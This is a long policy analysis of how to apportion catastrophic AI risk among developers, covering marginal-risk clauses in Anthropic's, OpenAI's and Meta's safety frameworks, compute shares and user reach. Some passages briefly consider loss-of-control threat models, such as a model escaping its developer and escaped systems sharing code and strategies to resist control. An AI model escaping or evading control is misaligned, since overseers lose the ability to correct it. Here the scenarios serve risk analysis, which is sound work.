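A company may want to relax its safeguards because it believes that a rival has released an equally powerful model with few protections. Williams and colleagues argue that the company must establish that the rival's model has crossed the relevant capability threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. They found no framework that explains how a company would establish these things.

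Developers find it hard to judge the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied a stricter set of protections, called ASL-3, because even with full access to the model it had not yet determined whether they were needed. To judge a rival's model, it might have to rely on published test results and press releases, which can exaggerate the model's abilities or rest on methods that are not comparable.

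Safeguards are even harder to compare, because companies keep some of them secret and outsiders cannot find them all by testing the finished model. Two companies can also achieve the same protection by different methods. Published safety frameworks give limited help, since many are vague about important points or omit them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Companies can test one another's models directly, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in a 2025 pilot, but this requires cooperation, which careless companies have the least reason to offer.

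The remaining judgement, about total risk, requires the company to decide how large an increase would be meaningful, then work out which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, without causing one. Williams and colleagues warn that commercial pressure can bias all of these judgements. Some mistakes are also more dangerous than others. A company that overrates a rival's model or underrates the rival's safeguards will drop protections that were reducing risk, while the opposite mistakes only leave it more careful than necessary. Even if the company is 80 percent sure of each of the three findings, it is only 51 percent sure of all three, assuming they are independent.

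### When would the total risk stay the same?

The argument for relaxing safeguards is most plausible for misuse, because one company's refusal to help a terrorist seems to achieve nothing if the terrorist can already get help from a rival's model. Williams and colleagues list conditions for this to be true of two equally capable models: attackers must know that the rival's model can help them, they must be able to switch to it easily, and the models must not have complementary strengths that make using both better than using one. The researchers call the first two conditions questionable and think the third is unlikely to hold.

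How much a company's filters reduce the total risk depends on whether attackers know about other models and can switch to them. In the earlier example, the large company has 100 would-be attackers a year, its filters stop 99 of them, and each one who gets through has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. If a rival offers an equally capable model without filters, and all 100 people know about it and can use it, the company's filters don't reduce the risk, which is 1 percent a year whatever the company does.

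Now suppose that 30 of the 100 people have heard only of the company's better-known model, and another 10 know about the rival's model but lack the hardware or skill to run it. These 40 run into the company's filters, while the other 60 use the rival's model. The risk is about 0.6 percent, and it would rise to 1 percent if the company removed its filters. The company's safeguards therefore prevent two fifths of the possible risk, even though a model without safeguards is freely available. If the other 60 people could do better by combining the two models, removing the filters would raise the risk even more.

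For accidents, the number of people exposed matters more than whether a dangerous model already exists. Williams and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that worsens users' mental health. If one company has already dropped its protections and a second does the same, the second company's users are newly at risk, and the harm to them is no smaller because the first company was also careless.

For loss of control, a second risky model could double a 1 percent chance that a model escapes its developer's control, unless both would fail because of the same flaw. Williams and colleagues add that escaped systems might exchange code and strategies and become harder to control together, so a second model can add risk even if it shares the first one's flaw.

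### Anthropic's policy from version 2.2 to version 3.4

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. Anthropic also had to consult governments. It broadened the exception in October 2024. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept the main promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk below acceptable levels. But if another developer passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate.

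Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement in February 2026, and none of the four updates up to July 2026 announced a change to the rules on marginal risk. Anthropic justifies the new policy as a response to a collective action problem, in which parties acting alone cannot get a result they could get together. It argues that if one developer paused to improve safety while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

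The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, Anthropic will keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. Its recommendations for the industry include stronger security, designed to stop much better-equipped thieves from stealing a model, but it will not promise to follow these recommendations alone. In an April update, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it sees fit.

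Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe this as a change of starting point. Under the old policy, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards for future models and could lower them if rivals were lax. It now begins with less demanding ones and will raise them if rivals do so, or if it has a clear lead. This also changes what happens when Anthropic does not know what its rivals are doing, which may be most of the time. The old policy kept the safeguards in place in that case, because Anthropic needed grounds for believing that a rival was careless before it could relax them. The new policy lets it proceed, because it must delay its own model to match competitors only if it has strong evidence that all those with comparable models are careful.

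Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose more if it judges that the industry-wide risk is high and goes ahead partly because of an argument from marginal risk. Anthropic defines this as an argument that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Its published risk report must then also cover what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards, how the comparison affected its assessment, any benefits of keeping its models available or advancing the frontier, and what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation.

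Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, approve a risk report. If the marginal risk argument plays a "major role" in the decision, the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body that also approves outside reviewers, must approve the report too. If Anthropic considers marginal risk part of its case but not a major part, it has to publish the extra analysis but does not need the extra approval.

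The word "unavoidably" is also open to interpretation. It clearly covers a rival's model that anyone can already download, but it may not cover one that a rival plans to train next year, since regulation or an agreement between companies might still prevent the training. The argument would be much harder to use if the word excluded planned models.

An outside review in late 2026 did not test these rules, because a company that can show its own models pose little risk does not need to compare them with its rivals' models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the danger that AI systems will greatly speed up AI research. METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, had access to a private version of Anthropic's report. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, although it thought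 it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### OpenAI's and Meta's clauses

OpenAI added a section on marginal risk to its safety framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but under more conditions than Anthropic set in version 2.2 of its policy. OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" that the other developer has done this and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim. OpenAI must therefore keep its safeguards in place when it doesn't know what its rivals have done, as Anthropic had to under its old policy.

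Meta's framework of February 2025 includes the comparison with other models in its definition of danger. A model reaches the critical threshold only if a specified catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model", so a Meta model can stay below that threshold if a rival's model would also enable the catastrophe. OpenAI, by contrast, first decides that its model is dangerous and then considers whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards.

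If two companies release models that could each enable the same attack, neither model is critical under a literal reading of Meta's definition. Last-in contributions have the same flaw. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, and a company could avoid this result by using some judgement. They also note that Meta weighs a model's benefits when deciding how to release models below the threshold. That could lead Meta to release a model with fewer protections, and other companies could then use that model as a baseline for weakening their own protections.

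### The case for comparing with rivals

Companies that use this measure argue that safeguards should be judged by what they achieve. According to OpenAI's framework, for example, a careless release by a rival would "limit the degree to which we can reduce risk using our safeguards". In the example of Cedar 4, the company would bear the whole cost of cancelling the release, which would reduce the total risk by 0.05 points, or one twelfth, and leave 0.55.

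Anthropic makes the stronger claim that one developer's restraint could leave the world less safe. This assumes that rivals would carry on regardless, and that a careful company needs to stay near the frontier to do useful safety research and influence policy. Williams and Freund agree that the collective action problem is real, but argue that a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted others to act. If they are right, a calculation that treats rivals' behaviour as fixed underestimates the effect restraint can have. Evidence on this main point of disagreement is scarce because, by Anthropic's own account, the situation it fears has not yet arisen.

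In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), offers a different defence of building AI. He rejects the idea that the technology has a fixed probability of disaster and argues that when many organisations can build powerful AI, how they build it "matters enormously". Whether someone can misuse a model to make a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards, and whether people lose control of it depends partly on how carefully the developer trains it. This is a good argument for having careful developers, but it gives little support for relaxing safeguards when a rival does, because if one developer's precautions make a large difference, so does removing them.

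Williams and Freund also see an advantage in Anthropic's openness. If Anthropic had kept its promise to pause but used the exception whenever the promise became too burdensome, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it was not. They prefer a company to admit what it will not do alone and publish its reasons. This favours the new policy over the old one, but it does not show that a small marginal risk is a good reason to proceed.

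### Objections and replies

A common objection is that small additions accumulate. Alaga and Chen warn that under post-AI baselines each model may appear safe enough while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. A company can also make its additions as small as it likes by taking smaller steps, according to the blog post that compared AI companies to a careless virus laboratory. Suppose the developer of Cedar 4 refuses to release any model that adds more than 0.1 points to the risk from its last one. Cedar 4 adds 0.20 points to the risk from Cedar 3, so it fails the test. But the company could reach the same level of risk on the same date by releasing three intermediate versions first, so that each of the four releases adds 0.05 points.

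A limit on how fast risk may rise would close this loophole. The blogger had not seen anyone propose one, but the AI Futures Project's monthly cap is such a limit. Alaga and Chen recommend that companies state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the aggregate risk by the time it becomes unacceptable, but they do not ask companies to stop using marginal risk. Anthropic's promise to admit when its models pose significant absolute risk partly meets these recommendations. However, publishing the total risk does not reduce it, and Williams and Freund doubt that a report of unacceptable risk would provoke the reaction that a pause would.

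Another objection is that the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. Suppose four companies have filters that stop 99, 98, 95 and 50 of every 100 dangerous attempts, and the three careful ones follow a rule like OpenAI's that requires them to stay above the worst. All three could drop to 51. If each of the three receives 100 attempts, the total that get through rises from 8 to 147. The rule prevents companies from undercutting one another, but it allows this fall. OpenAI also requires that the overall risk not meaningfully increase, which should rule out such a large drop, but only if companies can judge the overall risk accurately.

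Two features of Anthropic's policy could raise standards instead. First, if a competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, though it need not delay a model to do so. Williams and Freund welcome this as support for a "race to the top". Second, Anthropic will keep a set of protections whatever its rivals do. These seem to answer the objection better, because a careless rival cannot lower them.

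The moral objection is that people rarely accept "others do it too" as an excuse for endangering lives. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths. The blogger concedes that the excuse is sometimes acceptable, but doubts that it is when everyone's life is at risk. Even a tenth of a very large risk can be too much. If the risk of human extinction were 10 percent a year and ten companies contributed equally, each would add 1 percent, which is a hundred times the British limit for a nuclear plant's risk to a member of the public.

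Courts have faced the similar excuse that a harm would have happened anyway. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who spends time at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its own precautions would not have saved the worker. Each mine's last-in contribution is zero, although its Shapley share is a fifth. Courts in some jurisdictions would hold every operator liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could be held liable in the same way, especially a company that recognised a danger, introduced a safeguard and later weakened it because of a competitor. Such a company could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

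One reader of the blog post replied that it attacked an argument nobody makes. The reader said that people who build advanced AI at Anthropic do so because they think their work improves the odds of a good future, not because they think the harm they add is small. The blogger answered that the post was criticizing the use of marginal risk as an accepted standard, whatever individuals believe. Both can be right. Someone who expects to reduce the total risk does not need the excuse that others are also adding to it. But Anthropic and OpenAI wrote that excuse into their policies, and a company can rely on it without showing that it reduces the total risk.

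The blogger's more basic objection is that marginal risk discourages cooperation, because it focuses each company on what it can change alone. How serious this is depends on what the companies want. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by going ahead whatever the others do, so only outside enforcement or a binding agreement will stop them. In a stag hunt, each would prefer to hold back if it were sure the others would too. The blogger suggests that very high risks make a stag hunt more likely, since few people would want to run a project with an 80 percent chance of killing everyone, even if they had no rivals. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors would help in a stag hunt. But the promise requires strong evidence about what those competitors are doing, and Anthropic expects that in many cases it will lack the information to tell.

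## Share of computing power

People compare AI developers by computing power, or compute, partly because a data centre is harder to keep secret than a company's safeguards. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, calls AI's economic footprint "strikingly physical" and puts the cost of a one-gigawatt campus at about $41 billion. Projects of that size involve lenders, power companies and chip suppliers, many of which publish accounts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) mentions a satellite-based estimate of how much of SpaceX's Colossus 2 site was running in January 2026.

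Compute is crucial to making models more capable, so it has some connection with danger. It is also easy to divide, because shares of a stock of chips always sum to 100 percent, unlike last-in contributions, which can sum to almost anything.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which estimates who holds the world's AI chips, still leaves out chips smuggled into China despite American export controls. Van Nieuwerburgh adds that builders increasingly use leases and joint ventures, which separate the users of compute from its owners. An outsider may therefore know that a data centre exists without knowing whose models run in it.

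### What to count

A developer's compute can mean the calculations in one training run, all the capacity it uses for research, the capacity it uses to answer users' requests, or the chips it owns.

The final training run, which produces the model that customers use, takes a small part of a developer's research compute. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, with 9.6 percent going to the final runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, producing artificial training data, and models that OpenAI never released. Final runs took 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese companies. Chips sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the actual calculations than of the spending.

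A measure that covers only final training runs would miss most of what a developer does with its research chips. This matters for the risk of losing control of an AI, because an unreleased model can escape too.

Serving users takes much of the remaining compute. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving in 2025. Anthropic puts a larger share into research. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that serving customers took less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026.

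Ranking companies by the chips they own gives a very different result from ranking them by the chips they use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If risk were assigned by ownership, OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent their chips, would have almost none of it, and Oracle, which mainly rents its chips out, would have a good deal. Use is the better basis because the company that uses the chips decides what to train on them.

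### Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives median estimates of the compute that five American developers used for research, training and serving. The last column of the table compares these estimates with an estimated world total of 16 million working H100-equivalents.

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the five (%) | Share of all working AI compute (%) |
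|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28 | 11 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19 | 7 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16 | 6 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10 | 4 |
| Total | 6,127,000 | 100 | 38 |

Epoch AI converts a chip into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations the chip can perform per second by the number an H100 can perform. By this measure, one million of Google's TPUv7 chips equal about 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training. In other work, differences in memory and software can make one chip more useful than another with the same rating.

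The quality of the evidence varies by company. OpenAI disclosed 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI calculated how many chips that would power. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud spending gave nearly the same result, 1.64 million. The estimate for Anthropic starts from an OpenAI memo to investors, which said Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. As a rival, OpenAI may have had reasons to choose a low number. For SpaceXAI, Epoch AI's documentation gives 635,000 instead of 615,000, which barely changes the shares.

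The share also depends on the unit of measurement. Anthropic had 74 percent as much capacity as OpenAI in gigawatts and 68 percent as much in H100-equivalents, but it spent only 42 percent as much on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI suggests several explanations, including that Anthropic's capacity grew late in the year and that many of its chips were cheaper. A levy on spending would therefore favour Anthropic over OpenAI more than a levy on electricity would.

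The choice of denominator matters even more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Chips take time to install, so about 16 million were working if the delay is three months, and about 12 million if it is six. OpenAI had 11 percent of the 16 million or 15 percent of the 12 million, compared with 28 percent of the five-company total.

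OpenAI's share of the compute that matters for catastrophic risk is probably between 11 and 28 percent. The five-company total is too small a denominator because it leaves out the Chinese laboratories and everyone who runs open-weight models. The world total is too large because it includes chips used to choose advertisements or generate video, most of which have little to do with a catastrophe.

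Shares of research compute also differ from shares of all compute. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025, about 60 percent of its cloud bill. If Anthropic used the same proportion of its chips for research in December, it had about 720,000 H100-equivalents for research and 470,000 for serving. OpenAI, with an even split, had about 870,000 for each. On these figures, Anthropic had 82 percent as much compute as OpenAI for research but only 54 percent as much for serving. The two companies would therefore look similar in size in an assessment of what a laboratory might build, but OpenAI would be clearly ahead in an assessment of what users might do.

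These estimates are a year old, and the companies have grown quickly since. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, nearly as much as its cloud bill for all of 2025. OpenAI's president expected the company to spend $50 billion in 2026, about three times as much as the year before. Some outside forecasts put both companies at 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, in which case OpenAI's lead may have disappeared.

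### Chips with more than one claimant

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. Anthropic pays for the chips and records all the revenue. Under OpenAI's arrangement with Microsoft before 2026, OpenAI recorded only 20 percent of the revenue and did not pay for the chips. Epoch AI follows each company's accounts, so its figure for Anthropic includes the chips that cloud partners use to serve Claude, roughly 10 percent of the total, while its figure for OpenAI probably excludes the chips that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models. Including those chips could enlarge OpenAI's fleet by up to a quarter and raise its share of the five-company total from 28 to 33 percent.

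Whether to count a partner's chips toward a developer's share depends on the danger being measured. A criminal can misuse an OpenAI model just as well on Microsoft's chips as on OpenAI's own, so a measure of misuse should count both. A measure of research capacity should exclude the partner's chips, because the developer may not be able to switch them from serving models to research.

Rivals also rent chips to one another. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 site (about 280,000 H100-equivalents) and part of Colossus 2. Epoch AI credits rented capacity to the developer that uses it. Applying the Colossus 1 transfer to the December 2025 figures would raise Anthropic's share of the five-company total from 19 to 24 percent and lower SpaceXAI's from 10 to about 5.5 percent. Google has a similar deal with SpaceX for 110,000 chips, starting in October 2026.

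The owner of rented chips keeps some control over them. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and from March for the other. Forlini reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing also warns investors about Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its compute, compete with it, own stakes in it and buy its products. These companies could put their own needs first when chips are scarce. Crediting all rented compute to the user ignores the owner's control, but counting the owner as another party to the risk changes every developer's Shapley share, as adding the chip maker did in the earlier example.

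Google and Meta raise a different problem because they also use AI chips for recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that people see. Epoch AI estimates that Meta had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025 and that its frontier laboratory used about half. Google had about 3.4 million, of which Google DeepMind used 46 percent. The rest went to recommenders, other products and outside cloud customers. Epoch AI had little evidence for these splits. It calls its split for Meta "vibe-sy", and Meta's laboratory could have had anything from a third to four fifths of the company's chips in operation.

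Counting all the chips that Google and Meta had in operation would raise Google's share of the five-company total from 26 to 39 percent. OpenAI would fall from first place to roughly level with Meta in second, at about 20 percent each. This method would also count some chips twice, because Google rents part of its fleet to Anthropic. Excluding chips that run recommendation systems seems right for estimating present risk, because a system that ranks videos gives little help to a terrorist. But a parent company can reassign its chips, and Meta moved sharply towards frontier AI in late 2025. A regulator that wants to know how fast a laboratory could grow should therefore look at the parent's whole fleet.

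### Whether more compute means more danger

A developer's share of compute equals its share of risk only if risk rises in proportion to compute, which nobody has shown. If risk rose with the square of compute, OpenAI's share among the five would be 36 percent instead of 28, and SpaceXAI's would be 4.5 percent instead of 10. If risk rose with the square root, OpenAI would have 24 percent and SpaceXAI 14. The ranking is the same in all three cases, but the largest share is eight times the smallest under the square and less than twice the smallest under the square root.

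The ranking itself may also be wrong. Google DeepMind probably had more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025, but in May 2026 Epoch AI judged it to be behind both Anthropic and OpenAI in agentic coding, where a model carries out programming tasks largely by itself.

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Suppose that the compute needed for a given level of capability halves every year. A developer with an eighth of the leader's training compute could then reach the leader's present level in three years without buying more chips. Newer models also don't always use more training compute than older ones. OpenAI used to increase training compute about a hundredfold with each full generation of its GPT models, but GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, Epoch AI treats this as an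 exception and expects the growth to resume.

Models can also do better by reasoning at length before they answer, which moves some of the computation from training to use. Two systems may be equally good at finding a flaw in a bank's software, one because its developer trained it for longer and the other because it works on each problem for an hour. The second developer's training run is smaller. If that developer has published the model's weights, an attacker may run the hour of computation on their own computers, which no estimate of the developer's compute would include.

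Followers can save still more by learning from the leaders, whether by reading their publications, hearing rumours about what works, or training on a leading model's outputs (distillation). Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore need fewer experiments and spend a larger share of their research compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction but Z.ai does not, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

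Z.ai spent $216 million on research compute in the year to June 2025, about one twenty-third of what OpenAI spent in 2024. Yet in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, its GLM-5.3 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model and was six to seven months behind the best closed models. The comparison is loose, because Z.ai may have spent far more on GLM-5.3 than its older accounts suggest, but a small budget did not leave the company years behind. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* concludes more broadly that new frontier capabilities will probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

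Computing power seems to be a better guide to who will build a dangerous system first than to who will be able to build one a year later. Someone who fears the first system that escapes control therefore has good reason to watch the developers with the most computing power. A developer's small share gives little reassurance about misuse, because an attacker needs only a model that is good enough.

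### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers use compute to decide which developers to regulate. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, though they can also designate models on other grounds. California and New York set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) as well as the original training run.

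New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The New York State Senate text covers anyone who has started training a model and intends it to pass the threshold, so a developer can fall under the law before it has a finished product. Companies that only host or deploy other people's models are exempt, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The law therefore treats Anthropic, not Amazon, as the developer of a Claude model that runs on Amazon's chips. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that "large" frontier developers, which must publish safety protocols, are those with annual revenue above $500 million.

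Denain and Wu's cost formula can convert the thresholds into dollars. It divides the number of operations by the speed the chips actually achieve, then multiplies the resulting chip-hours by the hourly rental price. If H100-class chips run at a quarter of their theoretical speed and cost $2 an hour, a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations costs about $225 million and one of 10<sup>25</sup> about $22 million. OpenAI's whole fleet of December 2025 could have completed the larger run in under three days, and SpaceXAI's in about eight. A threshold at this level therefore can't distinguish between the five big developers or measure each one's share.

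It does separate them from smaller developers. By Denain and Wu's figures, MiniMax spent about $32 million on the final training runs for a year's models, and Z.ai spent about $27 million. At the prices above, none of those models came near 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and each company could have trained at most one above the European threshold.

Whether that is a fault depends on what the threshold is for. The California Legislature's analysis of the state's bill quotes a supporter saying that it deliberately covers only "well-resourced AI companies at the frontier". That fits Koessler and colleagues' view that compute should be only a first filter. But a filter fails if it lets dangerous models through, and critics have reason to think this one might. Denain and Wu observe that discussions of thresholds often refer to the final training run, although the full cost of developing a model is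 much higher, and that a competitor that learns from the leaders may be able to repeat the result for a fraction of that cost.

New York's original bill partly addressed copying, with a clause on distilled models. The governor signed an amended version in March 2026 that dropped both this clause and a $100 million training-cost test (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). A developer that distils a frontier model cheaply now falls under the law only if its own model passes 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

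California's lawmakers recognised the weakness when they wrote *California SB 53* (2025). The law includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or from companies behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need more legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review developments in the field every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

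## Number of users and extent of use

The computing power a developer uses to serve customers shows roughly how much people use its models, but not who uses them or for what. Deployment reach (the number of users and how heavily they use the models) is a more direct measure. The argument for it is that a model has more chances to do harm when more people rely on it. A developer's reach can look larger or smaller depending on what one counts.

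### What counts as use

Counting users is the simplest measure, but companies count them differently. Someone who opens an app once a month is included in a monthly total but usually not in a weekly one. A person who wants a recipe also counts the same as a programmer who works with a model all day.

Counting the text that models process captures heavy use better than counting users. This text is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026), Google's parent company, Alphabet, said its models processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through direct connections to customers' software in October 2026. That was more than four times the rate a year earlier, while monthly users of the Gemini app rose by only 54 percent. However, token counts don't distinguish harmless text, such as poetry, from dangerous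 text, such as attack code.

Revenue gives more weight to customers who pay for difficult work, but it also depends on prices. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue growth between the second and third quarters of 2026 by about $600 million, even as customers used its models more.

None of these measures was designed for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In early 2026, Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* reported more than 1.5 million weekly users for Antigravity, Google's platform for programming agents. This figure counts people, but one person can run a single agent or fifty overnight. The number of hours that agents work with nobody checking would be more informative about the risk.

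The last measure is access to critical systems. An agent with the passwords to a hospital's records can do damage directly, whereas a chatbot that only returns text can do so only if somebody acts on the text.

### The ranking in autumn 2026

OpenAI has the most users. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion a week by early November, according to ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026), while Alphabet reported just over 1 billion a month for the Gemini app. OpenAI's lead is probably larger than the difference between these figures, because its figure covers a week and Alphabet's covers a month. Rijo also cites estimates from Comscore, a market research firm, that ChatGPT received 50 percent of the prompts Americans sent to seven AI assistants in June and Gemini received 30 percent. That leaves at most 20 percent for Anthropic's Claude. Comscore did not publish its margins of error.

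Anthropic took in $17 billion in revenue in the third quarter, compared with $10 billion for OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is from The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

| Developer | People using its assistant | Share of US prompts, June 2026 (%) | Revenue, July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.2 billion a week | 50 | $10 billion |
| Google | Over 1 billion a month | 30 | No separate figure for Gemini |
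| Anthropic | No comparable figure | At most 20 | $17 billion |

These figures are not fully comparable, because Anthropic still counts sales through its cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Anthropic's method is better for measuring how much the models are used, because use is the same whichever company bills the customer. Even by that method, OpenAI would match Anthropic only if the sales it leaves out came to $7 billion a quarter, or 70 percent of the revenue it records.

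The ranking changes mainly because the companies have different customers. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) relays a report that nearly 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, which is fewer than one in ten of its users. About half of OpenAI's revenue comes from consumers, and that half works out to roughly $1.40 a month for each weekly user. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic has 11,900 customers worth more than $100,000 each. Even the people on its business plan who do not write code bring in an average of just under $75 a month, about fifty times as much as a ChatGPT user. Ranking by revenue instead of headcount therefore measures how much work companies hand over to AI rather than how many people talk to it.

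### Harm from ordinary use

Reach is most convincing as a measure of risk when the harm comes from ordinary use. The chatbot that worsens its users' mental health, which Williams and colleagues used as an example, is such a case. Every additional user is one more person at risk. A developer's share of the harm is then:

share of i = (users of i × harm per user of i) / (the sum of the same product for all developers)

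If every developer's model is equally harmful per user, each developer's share of the harm equals its share of the users.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 people has a mental health crisis each year, and that using a chatbot raises this to 1.1 in 10,000. A chatbot with 1.2 billion users would cause 12,000 extra crises a year, and one with 100 million users would cause 1,000. The larger developer would account for 92 percent of their combined harm, the same as its share of their users. But if the smaller developer's chatbot were twelve times as harmful per user, the two would do equal harm.

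The larger chatbot would have harmed 12,000 people, but nobody could say which ones. Its users would have 132,000 crises, so the chance that the chatbot caused any particular one is only 9 percent. *Artificial Intelligence and Aggregate Litigation* (2026) notes that some AI injuries can be shown statistically only for a group, and argues that lawsuits on behalf of the whole group could provide a remedy. Because there is no evidence about individual victims, exposure is a natural basis for dividing such harm.

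The count should include only the kind of use that creates the danger. If the danger came from talking aloud to a chatbot, the count for ChatGPT would start from the 250 million people who use its voice mode each week and exclude those who only dictate.

Ordinary use could also produce a sudden catastrophe if one fault affected every user at once. Suppose that a faulty update makes a chatbot give all its users the same dangerous advice, and that emergency services can cope if up to 500 million people receive it. A developer with 100 million users could not cause this disaster alone, but one with 1.2 billion could. The largest developer's share of the risk is therefore greater than its share of users. Tarashev and colleagues found a similar pattern for large banks.

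A developer's share of exposure can fall even as more people use its models. Hale (2026), in *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*, reported in June that ChatGPT had lost its majority of the market, although it had more than a billion monthly users. In the following quarter, ChatGPT gained about 200 million free users and 22 million paying ones. If OpenAI's models harm a constant proportion of users, OpenAI was doing more harm than before, and its share fell only because its rivals' harm was growing faster.

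### Attackers and models with few users

The number of users can be a very misleading measure of the risk from deliberate misuse, because one capable attacker may be enough to cause a catastrophe. In the earlier example of a large closed developer and a small open-weight one, the large developer had 99.8 percent of the known users but only 9 percent of the risk from biological attacks. This was partly because of its filters and partly because attackers are not a random sample of users. One in 5 million of the large developer's users was a would-be attacker, compared with one in 50,000 of the small developer's.

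The number of attackers therefore does not necessarily grow in proportion to the number of users. People who badly want help with a weapon have a reason to try the available models early. The 200 millionth person to sign up for free homework help adds to the exposure figures but probably very little to the risk of an attack.

User counts also combine people who use models of very different power. Since October 9, people with free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, after losing access to Flash and Pro. Google sells the newer Gemini 4 Argon to consumers only through its paid plans. It first released Gemini 4 Carbon, which its chief executive called the company's strongest frontier model, only to a group of trusted cyber defenders. An estimate of the risk from Carbon based on Gemini's billion users would therefore include people who cannot use it.

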